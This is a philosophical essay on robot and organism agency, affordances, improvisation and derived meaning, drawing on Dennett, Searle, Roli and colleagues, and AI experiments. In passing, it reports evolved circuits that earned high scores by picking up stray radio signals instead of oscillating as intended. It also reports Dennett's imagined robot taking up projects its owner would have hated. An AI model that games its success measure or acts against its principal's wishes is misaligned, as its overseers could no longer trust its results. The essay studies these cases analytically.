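In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. This Swampman walks home and appears to recognise Davidson's friends. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the intuition that Swampman's thoughts must be about something. That intuition threatens the theories of Millikan and Dretske, because he has no evolutionary past and hasn't learned anything.

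Suppose that, in a similar accident, a power surge scrambles an unused robot's memory and by chance leaves exactly the numbers that the trained robot acquired through practice. The duplicate climbs rough ramps to its charger and slides off the polished one, just as the trained robot does. But on the history-based view, $K$ has no function in the duplicate, so the slide isn't an error and reaching the charger isn't the duplicate's goal.

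This doesn't apply to ordinary copies. When a manufacturer installs the trained network in a thousand robots, each robot has those connections because they worked in the original, much as a chick has a heart because hearts worked in its ancestors. A chance duplicate will almost certainly never exist, but the example matters because an engineer who examined it and the trained robot could find no present difference between them, even though only the trained robot has a goal.

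Butlin accepts the corresponding conclusion about Swampman, who he thinks would not be an agent at first. Since he also thinks machines become agents gradually as they learn, the duplicate robot could presumably acquire goals through further training. It isn't absurd for history to matter in this way, since a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if it looks exactly like one.

Someone who finds the verdict unacceptable could instead use Robert Cummins's 1975 account, in which a part's function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the whole system. $K$ contributes as much to reaching the charger in the duplicate as in the trained robot, so relative to that capacity it has the same function in both. But an investigator has to choose which capacity to explain, and the robot also has a capacity to slide down polished ramps. This makes it harder to say that sliding is an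 error by the robot's own standard.

The history-based view looks less convincing if the lightning produces a living thing. A chance duplicate of *E. coli* would have no ancestors, but it would still fall apart without food. On the self-maintenance view, sugar is good for it immediately because of how the cell is organised now. Similarly, we can more easily doubt that Swampman's first words refer to anything than that a cut would be bad for him. History may therefore explain what a state is about without explaining what is good or bad for the system that has it.

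### Functions and interests

A heart has the function of pumping blood, but the animal has the interest in pumping, because the animal is better off when its heart pumps. A defender of the life-based view can say that training gives the robot's parts functions, and perhaps gives the whole robot a goal, but that the robot is no better off when it reaches that goal.

Engineers could, for example, reward a robot for driving off a table. It would learn to find the edge, steer round obstacles and drop to the floor. Staying safely on the table would be a failure by its trained standard. Butlin's conditions do not exclude such a goal, but hardly anyone would conclude that the fall was good for the robot.

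It is also not obvious that the reward itself benefits a robot. The reward is a number that a program uses to adjust the network. After training, engineers can stop calculating it, and on Butlin's account the robot still has its goal. Butlin doesn't claim that the robot also has an interest in reaching that goal. He uses "norm" broadly, for any non-arbitrary standard of success or of better and worse performance. Anyone who thinks trained goals are enough for significance therefore needs a further argument.

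One possible argument is that the bacterium is in the same position as the robot, because natural selection preserves traits that help organisms reproduce, whether or not those traits are good for the individual. Some strains of *E. coli* make colicins, poisons that kill competing bacteria. A cell that releases them typically bursts and dies, while its immune relatives benefit. On the selected-effects theory, the genes that burst the cell are performing their function. If natural selection can give the bacterium norms without regard to its good, we can't deny that the robot has norms just because its training happens without regard to the robot's good. Dennett draws the wider conclusion that human purposes also derive from natural selection.

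This is a good reply to anyone who derives the bacterium's interests from evolution. But Di Paolo's account doesn't depend on evolutionary history. By his standard, bursting is bad for the cell even when it benefits the cell's relatives.

In bacteria, the standards set by selection and self-maintenance usually agree, because a cell must survive long enough to divide. In a robot, the standards set by training and self-maintenance agree only if the designers choose a suitable reward. The same reinforcement learning method can train a robot to reach its charger, which helps to keep it running, or to drive off a table, which may destroy it.

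The comparison with evolution shows that a norm can belong to a system even if the process that produced it was not directed at the system's good. Human pain came from such a process, and it matters to the person who feels it. But natural selection explains why people feel pain when they burn a hand, not why the pain is bad for them. Similarly, a robot's training history can explain why it has a goal, but not whether reaching that goal makes the robot better off.

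## Whether algorithms can find uses that nobody listed

We can more easily observe whether a robot can find a new way to reach its charger than whether it is better off for getting there. Roli and colleagues argue that organisms can find new uses for things but that no algorithm can. If they are right, organisms and machines differ in what they can do, and we can look for that difference without first settling what matters to a bacterium.

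By an algorithm they mean any procedure that could run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The ability they think it lacks is improvisation. In one of their examples, a person with a leaking ceiling wraps a cork in a wax-soaked rag, stuffs it into the hole and holds it there with duct tape. Nobody made the cork or the rag for this purpose. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

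1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. Nobody can deduce one use of an object from another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction, within a set of categories that somebody has fixed beforehand.
4. An algorithm can therefore find a use only if the use is already in those categories or follows from them.
5. A use of that kind is not new.
6. No algorithm can therefore find a new affordance.

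Since organisms do find new affordances, Roli and colleagues conclude that no algorithm could reproduce everything organisms do.

### The engine block and the coconut

Manufacturers make engine blocks to power cars. Roli and colleagues point out that a block could also serve as a tractor chassis, hold wine bottles in its cylinder bores, weigh down paper or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Someone who uses it as a paperweight needs to know only that it is heavy, and she can't deduce from its weight that its corners would crack a coconut.

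A planning program could work out that the block can break coconuts if programmers specified that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues accept this, but they don't count it as discovery, because the use already followed from what the programmers specified.

Roli and colleagues then imagine a robot whose goal is to open coconuts. Its only tool is an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight, and throwing the coconuts against a wall doesn't work. The robot moves about at random and bumps into the block. It registers that the block is hard and sharp and has moved to the left, but it can't tell which of these facts will help. If it tips the block over, it may crack a coconut that happens to be lying there. When a solution needs several properties at once, the robot can't tell after each step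 whether it is any closer to its goal. Roli and colleagues therefore call the whole search "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

Roli and colleagues argue that although neural networks find patterns nobody told them about, designers still implicitly fix a network's categories by choosing the variables, the training scenario and the function that measures improvement. They say that a chess program's surprising moves also follow from the rules, and that the program simply searches further than a person can. They compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways, but only in those their shapes allow. A person can also use sticky tape and a cutter to combine the bricks in other ways.

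### Relevance before reasoning

The robot's difficulty in identifying which fact will help is a version of the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original problem in 1969, when they were trying to represent actions in logic. A program that moves a cup has to record that the cup is somewhere else, but also that the walls are the same colour and the door is still shut, and writing out everything that stays the same would be tedious. Philosophers took up the broader question of how a system can identify what is relevant to its task without checking all its information.

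In 1984, Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before acting. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. With a third robot, the bomb explodes while it is still listing the facts it should ignore.

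Roli and colleagues trace this criticism of AI to a 1965 work by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus came to argue that people don't normally use rules to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones, because their bodies, needs and skills already make some things in a situation stand out.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain this ability in biological terms. Relevance realization means picking out what matters in a situation, which turns a vague predicament into a problem definite enough to reason about. What matters depends on the creature as well as its surroundings. A porpoise and a microscopic paramecium both live in water, but the porpoise has to deal with the water's flow, while the paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it and it has to drill its way through.

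They give several reasons for thinking that no algorithm could fully capture this process. Nobody can list all the features that might turn out to be relevant, and relevant features share no property that a program could look for. To search for the right features, a program would first need a set of options, and choosing that set would require another search, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't help, because the program must first recognise which situation calls for which rule. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms avoid this regress because they have goals of their own, which come from having to keep themselves alive.

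But the regress stops wherever something supplies a starting point without a search. Evolution gave *E. coli* its receptors, so the cell never has to work out that the colour of the flask is irrelevant. Training can do something similar for a machine. The wheeled robot that learned to drive through a cluttered room came to rely on a tiny part of its scanner data, which nobody had selected in advance. Jaeger and colleagues could fairly reply that the robot's designers had already narrowed the problem to driving through a room. That makes the achievement modest, but the robot still learned which data were relevant without being told.

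Jaeger and colleagues also call their case an incompleteness argument. They accept that algorithms can imitate parts of relevance realization and deny only that an algorithm could capture all of it. An algorithm could find many new uses even if they are right, so their argument gives little support to the claim that an algorithm can't find any.

### What an unlistable set rules out

*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) contains an earlier version of the argument about uses, with a screwdriver instead of the engine block. The uses of a screwdriver have no definite number and, unlike whole numbers, no natural order. The paper concludes that no procedure can list them all and that there is in general "no effective procedure to search for a new use of a screwdriver".

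These are different claims. Let $U$ be the set of all uses, $N$ the uses that nobody has listed, and $A$ any procedure. The two conclusions are

$$\neg\exists A\;\forall u\in U:\; A \text{ finds } u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\exists A\;\exists u\in N:\; A \text{ finds } u.$$

The claim that every procedure misses some use is different from the claim that no procedure ever finds an unlisted use. The first could easily be true while the second is false, just as no angler can catch every fish in the sea but many catch one.

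Mathematics is a closer parallel. Kurt Gödel's work implies that no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing some falsehoods. Yet programs do prove new theorems. In 1996, a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Roli and colleagues compare their own argument to Gödel's, and add that number theory still works well for most problems. By the same reasoning, algorithms might find most of the new uses that anyone needs.

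To search for a use, a robot needs actions to try and a way to tell whether they worked, but not a list of uses. Suppose the coconut robot has ten basic movements and some sequence of six of them would crack the nut (the numbers are invented). At ten seconds each, the robot could try all 10⁶ sequences of that length in about 116 days, without any concept of a nutcracker. Trying all sequences of eight movements would take about 32 years.

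So the complaint about blind luck is a good one, but it is about how long a robot would take to find a use, not whether it could. A robot could save time by practising in a simulation, or by repeating any action that dented the shell. Roli and colleagues are right that some tasks give no such hint until the final step, but a person who had never seen a nutcracker would find those tasks hard too.

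Natural selection also searches without a list of possible uses. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* describes how a part of a bacterium, a "molecular screwdriver", might happen to do something new that helps the cell, after which selection would spread the change. Something similar happened in Richard Lenski's laboratory, where populations of *E. coli* lived for decades in flasks that contained citrate as well as sugar. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but after more than 30,000 generations, one population began to. Roli and colleagues hold that evolution can keep producing new things like this only because organisms are already agents. That may be true, but the mutations that let the bacteria feed on citrate were not a cell's attempt to reach a goal.

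### Fixed rules and learned categories

The claim that an algorithm works within fixed categories can mean that the form of its input and output is fixed, or that the way it groups its input is fixed. Programmers fix the form, such as pixels from a camera and commands to a motor, but they don't have to fix the grouping.

There are $2^{100}$ possible black-and-white images of ten pixels by ten, or about $10^{30}$. A yes-or-no category, such as "a ramp I can climb", picks out some of these images, so there are $2^{2^{100}}$ possible categories. The programmer who chose the grid didn't list these categories, and which of them a network learns depends on its training. The evolved controllers that recognised a triangle from two pixels used a category that their designers had trouble understanding even afterwards.

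Roli and colleagues would say that all these categories were there implicitly. If that means every category the learning rule could ever produce, it is true, but it is also true of animals. The New Caledonian crow, which they cite as a brilliant improviser, has a brain and senses that limit what it can learn. They might answer that organisms can rebuild themselves, whereas a program only adjusts its settings. But a crow doesn't grow a new organ when it works out how to use a stick.

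A robot's program also doesn't contain the outcomes of the robot's actions. When the robot hits a coconut against the block, its sensor readings depend on the coconut. Someone with the program and all the sensor readings could deduce every movement the robot makes, but nobody could deduce from the program alone that the coconut will break. The claim that nothing new can come in is much more plausible for a program running in a closed simulation, where programmers also wrote the laws of nature.

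### A circuit that picked up radio signals

An experiment with real hardware, published in 2002, tests this point better than an imaginary robot does. In *The Evolved Radio*, Bird and Layzell describe trying to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, without the capacitors that engineers usually use to set its timing. They used a board with ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination. A computer tried patterns of switch settings on the board, scored each circuit, and bred the next generation from the highest-scoring ones.

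The target was 25,000 cycles a second. The computer took 20 readings over two thousandths of a second and calculated

$$\text{score} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big),$$

where $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ the lowest and highest frequencies among the readings, and $k$ a constant. (Below 60 cycles a second only $a$ counted, so that hum from the mains earned nothing extra.) A circuit that holds steady at the target gets the full second term, $k \times 25{,}000$. One that wanders between 20,000 and 30,000 around the same average gets two-thirds of that. The score included strength because a network of transistors hardly ever oscillates by chance, and the search needed something to reward at the start.

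Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady just long enough for the circuits to score well. The tracks on the circuit board were acting as an aerial, although the experimenters had not included one among the components or meant the circuits to receive anything.

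Other circuits exploited their surroundings in stranger ways. Some in earlier experiments worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to earth. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The experimenters also simulated one of the successful circuits, including every stray electrical effect they expected, but the simulation didn't oscillate.

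This is the best counterexample to the claim that an algorithm can't find new uses. The breeding program was an ordinary algorithm whose categories were switch settings and scores. It contained nothing about radio, and no one could have deduced the result from it without knowing which computers were switched on in the room. Roli and colleagues explicitly extend their conclusion to robots, which also consist of a program joined to a physical device. The example therefore counts against their conclusion even if the physical circuit, rather than the algorithm, found the new use.

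Bird and Layzell argue that evolving a new kind of sensor in a simulation is practically impossible, because the programmer must decide beforehand which features of the surroundings exist and how they affect the circuit. In their view, a device has a new sensor when the device, rather than the experimenter, determines which disturbances count as useful signals.

### Surprises in closed worlds

Even in a simulation, a system can find uses that its programmers never thought of. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, some boxes and two ramps. Players could move, grab an object or lock it in place. If every hider was out of sight, the hiders received a reward of 1 and the seekers −1. If a seeker saw any hider, the rewards were reversed.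 Players received a penalty of 10 for leaving the play area and no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders had begun to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before the seekers could move. The team expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers were taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because players could move themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. The hiders then also learned to lock all the boxes.

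Nobody had listed "vehicle" among the uses of a box. Roli and colleagues would rightly say that the use was still implicit in the program's physics. They make the same point about Avida, a program in which digital creatures evolve: the creatures can exploit a "new" food only because programmers made it a possible food. But a real engine block's ability to crack coconuts is implicit in real physics in the same way. If a use can't be new when physics already allows it, then people have never found a new use either.

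Baker and colleagues gave the trained hide-and-seek players other tests, such as building and navigation, and the players did only modestly better than untrained ones on several of them. They had probably learned something useful about boxes in hide-and-seek, but not what boxes are good for in general. When the layout varied less during training, fewer of the strategies appeared.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an archive of surprising stories about artificial evolution. It collects 26 newer surprises, most of them from the researchers who witnessed them. One is the program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016. Players learn to make this kind of move, a shoulder hit, on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought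 the person placing its stones had made a mistake. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that systems trained by reward can create knowledge that people didn't have. Roli and colleagues could accept all these facts and still call the results combinatorics, because the rules of Go fix every legal move. The two sides use "new" differently. A move can follow from the rules of the game and still be new to everyone who has ever played it, and that kind of newness is enough for someone who needs to crack a coconut.

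### Improvised tools

Language models seem well suited to tests of improvisation, because an experimenter can describe a predicament and ask what to do. Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) assembled 1,683 household and outdoor problems, such as rolling out dough with a wine bottle, in *MacGyver*. GPT-4 drafted each problem, added details that ruled out the easy solution, and then added objects that didn't help. Human judges found 1,306 of the problems solvable, and 1,073 of these required using an object in an unusual way.

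GPT-4 gave an efficient solution to 18.9% of the solvable problems and an unworkable one to 37.5%. For instance, it suggested lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks. On a sample of 323 problems, most of the models tested got 35% to 42% right, compared with 65.1% for a person picked at random. Much of GPT-4's trouble came from offering solutions to problems that had none. The average participant was slightly worse than GPT-4 at coming up with a solution. Tian and colleagues suspect this was due to functional fixedness, the human tendency to see only the ordinary use of a familiar object.

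*Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023) describes RoboTool, a system that connects a language model to robots. One part picks out the facts that decide whether a task is feasible, the next writes a plan, another calculates the details of each movement, and the last writes the code. The paper reports that RoboTool could choose suitable tools, use several in sequence and make new ones, and that it did better than four alternatives when a task needed precise or creative tool use. But it relied on existing software to describe the scene and identify where the robot could grip each object, so it didn't have to discover those possibilities from the camera image.

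*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. The researchers had GPT-5.2 divide about 3,800 everyday objects into parts and describe some 157,000 uses for them. For each problem, they chose a use and then generated a situation in which it would be the best solution. The model being tested is given the situation, the objects and the properties of every part, and has to choose an object and the part that would do the job. To open a sealed box, for example, it might choose the tip of a key.

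On about 14,000 tasks, ten models chose the right object 51% of the time on average, but chose both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. The best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 62% and 26%. Larger models did only a little better than medium-sized ones, and all the models did better on common uses than on rare ones. In a preliminary study with 100 of the MacGyver problems, telling a model to go through each tool's parts and properties before answering raised the average feasibility of its solutions only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5.

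These low scores may reflect a narrow answer key as well as poor physical reasoning. GPT-5.2 scored only 18% on the object and part, although it had generated the uses and the tasks. Another language model checked that each intended answer was the best one available, but a model gets no credit for proposing a different part that would work just as well. GPT-5.2 is also older than GPT-6.2 Astra, which controlled the simulated humanoid described earlier, so the scores don't show how well the newest models would do.

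Tests of this kind can't decide the argument. A model may succeed by reproducing a use described in its training text, in which case somebody had already listed it. One model's failure doesn't show that no algorithm could succeed, just as one person's functional fixedness doesn't show that people can't improvise. The radio circuit is only one device, but it is better evidence because the program that produced it wasn't trained on text.

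### Who supplied the measure of success

Roli and colleagues can reply that none of these systems chose what to look for. Bird and Layzell's experiment depended on a score that people wrote. Baker's team decided that hiders would get a reward of −1 for being seen, and Qian's team decided what counted as a right answer.

That is true, but it defends a different claim. A use has to serve some purpose, but the person who finds the use need not have that purpose. Psychologists sometimes test creativity by asking people how many uses they can think of for a brick. Someone may suggest propping up a shelf, crushing garlic and breaking a window without wanting to do any of these things. A locksmith may devise a new way of opening a safe because a client wants what is inside.

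Roli and colleagues confuse finding a use with wanting the result when they infer that an algorithm can't find new affordances because nothing matters to it. If the robot cracks the coconut on the engine block, it has found the use, even if its owner wanted the coconut. Whether the robot could want it too depends on where goals come from, which Roli and colleagues explain with their account of self-maintenance. The fact that an engine block has unlisted uses doesn't support that account.

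Bacteria give further reason to doubt that improvisation is the mark of a genuine affordance relation. An *E. coli* cell inherits its way of swimming, and nobody has seen it do anything as inventive as riding a box across a room. Roli and colleagues say that bacteria must be able to exploit new opportunities to some limited degree, because the evolution of more complex behaviour had to start somewhere. Their theory requires this, but they have not observed a cell doing it. If finding new uses were the test, the simulated seekers would have a better claim to affordances than the cell does.

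## Whether significance borrowed from people is only imitation

If a robot cracks a coconut on an engine block for an owner who wants to eat it, the robot has found a use for the block, but the owner supplied the reason for looking. Critics of artificial intelligence have long argued that a machine's words, maps and signals also have meaning only through people. Such significance is derived, meaning that something has it only because of another being's purposes or interpretations. A red traffic light, for example, means "stop" only because road users treat it that way.

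### The charge that machine meaning is parasitic

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) made the charge with a thought experiment. He imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching some shapes with others. People outside hand in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules and hands back other shapes. If the rules are good enough, nobody can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that it doesn't understand anything either.

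Some critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not know what the shapes meant. This didn't persuade everybody, because a system running in his head might understand things that he doesn't.

Others suggested putting the computer in a robot. Searle replied that some of the shapes he receives might then come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out might move its legs, but he wouldn't know this and would follow the rules as before. We can also imagine him inside the charging robot, where one shape arrives when the battery is low and another turns the wheels towards the dock. The robot reaches the dock although he doesn't know that there is a dock, a battery or a robot.

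Searle thought people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". Philosophers call the way a belief or desire is about something *intentionality*, and Searle wrote that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and ...".

In a 1992 book, Searle used thirst to make a further distinction. A thirsty person really is in a state of wanting water. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way. A lawn that needs watering is "thirsty" only as a figure of speech. On this scheme, the charging robot's stored map is like the French sentence, and its "hunger" is like the lawn's thirst. Searle would presumably class a bacterium's "search" for food with the lawn's thirst too, because a bacterium has no brain. His argument is therefore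 little help to anyone who wants to grant affordances to the bacterium but not to the robot.

Searle also warned against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. His warning rightly applies to a simulated robot in a simulated house, but a physical robot that reaches its dock actually charges its battery. The comparison with rain can therefore count only against the further claim that the robot wants to charge or understands what it is doing.

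Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, drew a narrower conclusion from the Chinese room. He wrote that a program's symbols, like the words in a book, have meaning that is "parasitic" on the meanings in readers' heads. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from an all-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more symbols. A cryptologist might eventually manage it, because she already has a language and knows a good deal about the world, but Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning a *first* language.

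Harnad's remedy was to connect some symbols to the senses. A horse detector would pick out the features that distinguish horses from animals they could be confused with, and the system would attach the name "horse" to whatever set off the detector. The system would have to learn most of these features from experience, and Harnad suggested neural networks for this. Once "horse" and "stripes" were grounded this way, the system could learn "zebra" from a description.

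The vision-language model has something like these detectors because it learned from pictures together with words, so it is better off than the person with the dictionary. But "chair" is easier to ground than "can be sat on", because a photograph often doesn't show whether a seat will hold an adult. For that, the model depends heavily on what people have written about seats.

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn", a phrase Chemero later used about language models. Haugeland argued that people can follow stories about guilt, folly or self-respect only because they care who they are. A better camera wouldn't answer this complaint, because a model that identified every rickety chair correctly still would not care if somebody fell.

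Jaeger starts from an encyclopaedia's definition of a software agent as a program that acts "on behalf of an individual or an organization", and concludes that an algorithm either acts for somebody else or doesn't act at all. He proposes renaming artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry".

The phrase "on behalf of" can't settle whether a system has a stake in what it does, because that is a separate matter from whether it serves someone. A guide dog leads its owner across the road on her behalf, but the dog also has needs of its own, such as food. Some programs serve nobody. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer much faster than he had intended. It disrupted thousands of machines and benefited no one, including Morris, but this doesn't show that the program had purposes of its own.

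### Origin, content and value

A machine can depend on people in at least three ways: for its *origin*, if they built or trained it; for its *content*, if its categories come from what people have said or labelled; and for its *value*, if its successes and failures count only for people. Harnad's complaint is about content and Haugeland's is about value. Jaeger argues from origin to value when he infers that an algorithm can have no goals of its own because people gave it its objectives.

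A guide dog depends on people for its origin and for some of what things mean to it, but it also has interests of its own. Breeders produced it, and trainers taught it to stop at kerbs, which mean little to an untrained dog. A broken leg would still be bad for the dog, even if nobody needed guiding that day.

One way to separate the three in machines is to ask what would remain if everyone disappeared but the electricity stayed on. If a camera in a kitchen kept sending pictures to the vision-language model, the model would still report that the chair can be sat on. In one sense the report would be correct, since the chair would hold a person if there were one. And if training gave the model's internal states the function of tracking chairs, they would keep that function, because the disappearance wouldn't change how the model was trained.

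In a footnote to *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) ask how we would value a language model that was the only way to access an extinct human culture. It would be precious to whoever found it. Some of its content could survive the loss of everyone who supplied it. But until someone found the model, a correct answer about a chair would be worth no more than a wrong one, because there would be nobody for the answers to help or harm.

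The charging robot would keep more of its significance without people. If it learned by reinforcement learning which ramps it could climb, its categories came from ramps and electrical contacts, not from human reports. (A robot that follows a map labelled by engineers depends on people for more of its content.) It would still drive to the dock, and missing the dock would still leave it stranded, which would be an error by the standard it acquired in training. But a robot vacuum cleaner would be recharging to clean floors that nobody used. Unless charging is good for the robot itself, it would no longer be good for anyone.

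A system can need people's help without borrowing its significance from them. If people disappeared, many pet dogs would starve and the *E. coli* that live in human intestines would lose their home, while the robot, with its solar-powered dock, might outlast them all. But starving would be bad for a dog, so its hunger is its own even though it depends on people for food. The thought experiment tests whether things could still go well or badly for the system, and a system can pass without surviving for long.

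### Dennett's robot for a sleeping passenger

Dennett denied that there is any deep difference between the borrowed purposes of machines and the original purposes of people. His reply begins with how we predict behaviour. We could predict a chess computer's next move by working through its circuits or its program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win, believes its queen is in danger and will respond sensibly. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if such predictions work reliably, and there is no further fact about whether it *really* has them.

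*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes Dennett's idea as rooting intentionality in a stance that we are free to adopt or not. That makes it sound as if purposes depend on the observer, which is what Searle said about machines. Dennett answered that people choose whether to take the stance but not whether it works. Somebody who refused to treat a chess computer as trying to win would miss a real pattern in its moves, and would probably lose.

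Daniel Dennett used a drinks machine to question whether any system's meaning comes purely from within. The machine was built in the United States to accept quarters. It enters a certain state when a quarter drops in, and if a metal slug puts it into that state, it has made a mistake. The machine might then be shipped to Panama and installed there to accept a local coin that happens to have the same effect. Entering that state in response to the Panamanian coin would have been a mistake before the move but is correct after it, even though the machine's insides are the same and only people's use of it has changed.

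Most people will agree about the drinks machine but say that their own thoughts are different. Dennett's longer thought experiment, from the same 1987 essay, is aimed at these people. Suppose you want to be alive in the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep until then in a capsule. The capsule needs energy and protection for some four hundred years, and you can't count on later generations to provide them. A fixed shelter, even at a well-chosen site, couldn't move if conditions there became dangerous, so you decide to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and escape danger.

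You will be asleep, so you can't steer the robot. You also can't foresee what it will meet, including other robots with their own passengers, which may compete with it for fuel or be worth cooperating with. So the robot must be able to assess its own condition, form plans and derive smaller goals from its main goal of keeping you alive. It might even misjudge what that goal requires and take up projects you would have hated.

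If Searle is right, all the robot's purposes are derived from yours, however clever it becomes. Dennett then applies the same reasoning to us. Natural selection favoured bodies that got copies of their genes into later generations. We are, in Richard Dawkins's phrase, survival machines for our genes, which puts us in the robot's position and our genes in the passenger's. So if the robot's purposes are unreal because they derive from something else, so are ours. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) stood by this suggestion and was puzzled that philosophers dismissed it as too radical, given that the biology isn't controversial.

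Everything that has purposes got them from some earlier process. If that made them fake, no purposes would be genuine. This is a strong argument against the objection that an artificial system's purposes are fake because they came from people.

The argument is weaker on the dependence of value, because genes are not much like the passenger. The passenger wants to wake up and would die if the robot failed. Genes have no desires, and a gene doesn't benefit from having a million copies. Dennett admitted that it looks embarrassing to derive our purposes from things that have purposes only figuratively. He replied that the reasons for which natural selection favours a design are real even though nobody thought of them. Perhaps they are, but such reasons can't benefit from anything. When a person eats, there is no one else to whom the benefit could really belong.

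A defender of the life-based view can add that an organism sustains its own norms now, whatever produced it. Suppose the capsule fails without any signal in 2100 and the passenger dies. The robot doesn't detect this and keeps searching for fuel for another three centuries. If its success mattered only for her sake, all this effort is pointless, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

The closest biological parallel is a mule. Mules are almost always sterile, so a mule's efforts won't pass on its genes, but it still needs to eat, and starving is bad for it. Things can be good or bad for the mule even though its genes have no future, whereas nothing seems to be good or bad for the robot once its passenger is gone.

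The defender's reply separates the mule from today's charging robot, which relies on people for every spare part, but it doesn't separate living things from every possible machine. Dennett's robot looks after itself for centuries, so it might have to replace its own parts as an organism does. If it did, the defender would have the same reason to say that the robot sustains its own norms. In a 1994 lecture to the Royal Society, Dennett called human beings themselves "a sort of robot", made up of self-controlling and self-sustaining mechanisms.

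### What a postbox offers

People depend on one another for much of what their surroundings offer them. Gibson's postbox affords posting only in a community with a postal system. The British psychologist Alan Costall argued in the 1990s that affordances must be understood socially, because people make most of the things around them and show each other how to use them. He later wrote of *canonical* affordances, meaning what a thing is for. Someone can stand on a chair to change a light bulb, but a chair is for sitting on, and a child learns this from other people as well as from its shape.

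In 2014 the philosophers Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein built this into their definition of affordances as relations between aspects of the material environment and abilities available in a *form of life*. The term comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein and means a shared way of living with its own regular practices. On this definition, the postbox offers anyone whose form of life includes sending letters the possibility of posting one, even if they have never done so.

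A girl posts a letter to her grandmother. Other people made the postbox, told her what it was for and will carry the letter. She could have worked out from the size of the slot and her hand that the letter would fit, but not that it would arrive. If the postal service closed down overnight, the box would look the same, but she could no longer use it to send a letter. Her relation to the postbox depends on people for its origin, content and continued existence. Yet nobody would say that she is only imitating someone who posts letters, since her letter arrives and she is pleased that it does.

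Her two-year-old brother, who has watched her, pushes a toy brick through the slot. He *is* imitating, because he has copied the movement without the practice that gives it its point. But he may enjoy himself a great deal, so someone can imitate an activity and still have a stake in what he is doing.

Now suppose a household robot takes the letter to the box. Unlike the boy, it has put a real letter into a real postal system, and the letter will arrive just as surely as if the girl had taken it. But the robot's position differs somewhat from the girl's, because the letter's arrival doesn't matter to it. It has taken part in a human practice and done the job properly for people who care about the result.

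### Taking part without being an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar conclusion about language models. Their conditions for autonomous agency are close to those of the life-based view. A system must, like a bacterium, sustain itself as a distinct individual, get its norms from doing so, and be the source of what it does.

A language model fails the first condition because it depends for its existence on people and machines that it doesn't maintain. It isn't even clear what the individual would be, though it could be the stored numbers, the text passing through them or the hardware, which operates in the same way whatever the text is about. The model fails the second condition because it isn't precarious and its standard of success in training came from outside. Barandiaran and Almendros judge that it partly meets the third. A prompt starts it, but each word it produces becomes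 part of the input for the next, so it partly shapes what it goes on to produce.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They say that a model can identify its mistakes when asked but never "realizes" them unprompted. In January 2025, however, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a model that had learned during training to stop partway through a problem, recheck its work and try another approach. This weakens their point about behaviour more than their point about norms, because the model learned to do this from a reward for correct answers, and its developers had decided what counted as correct.

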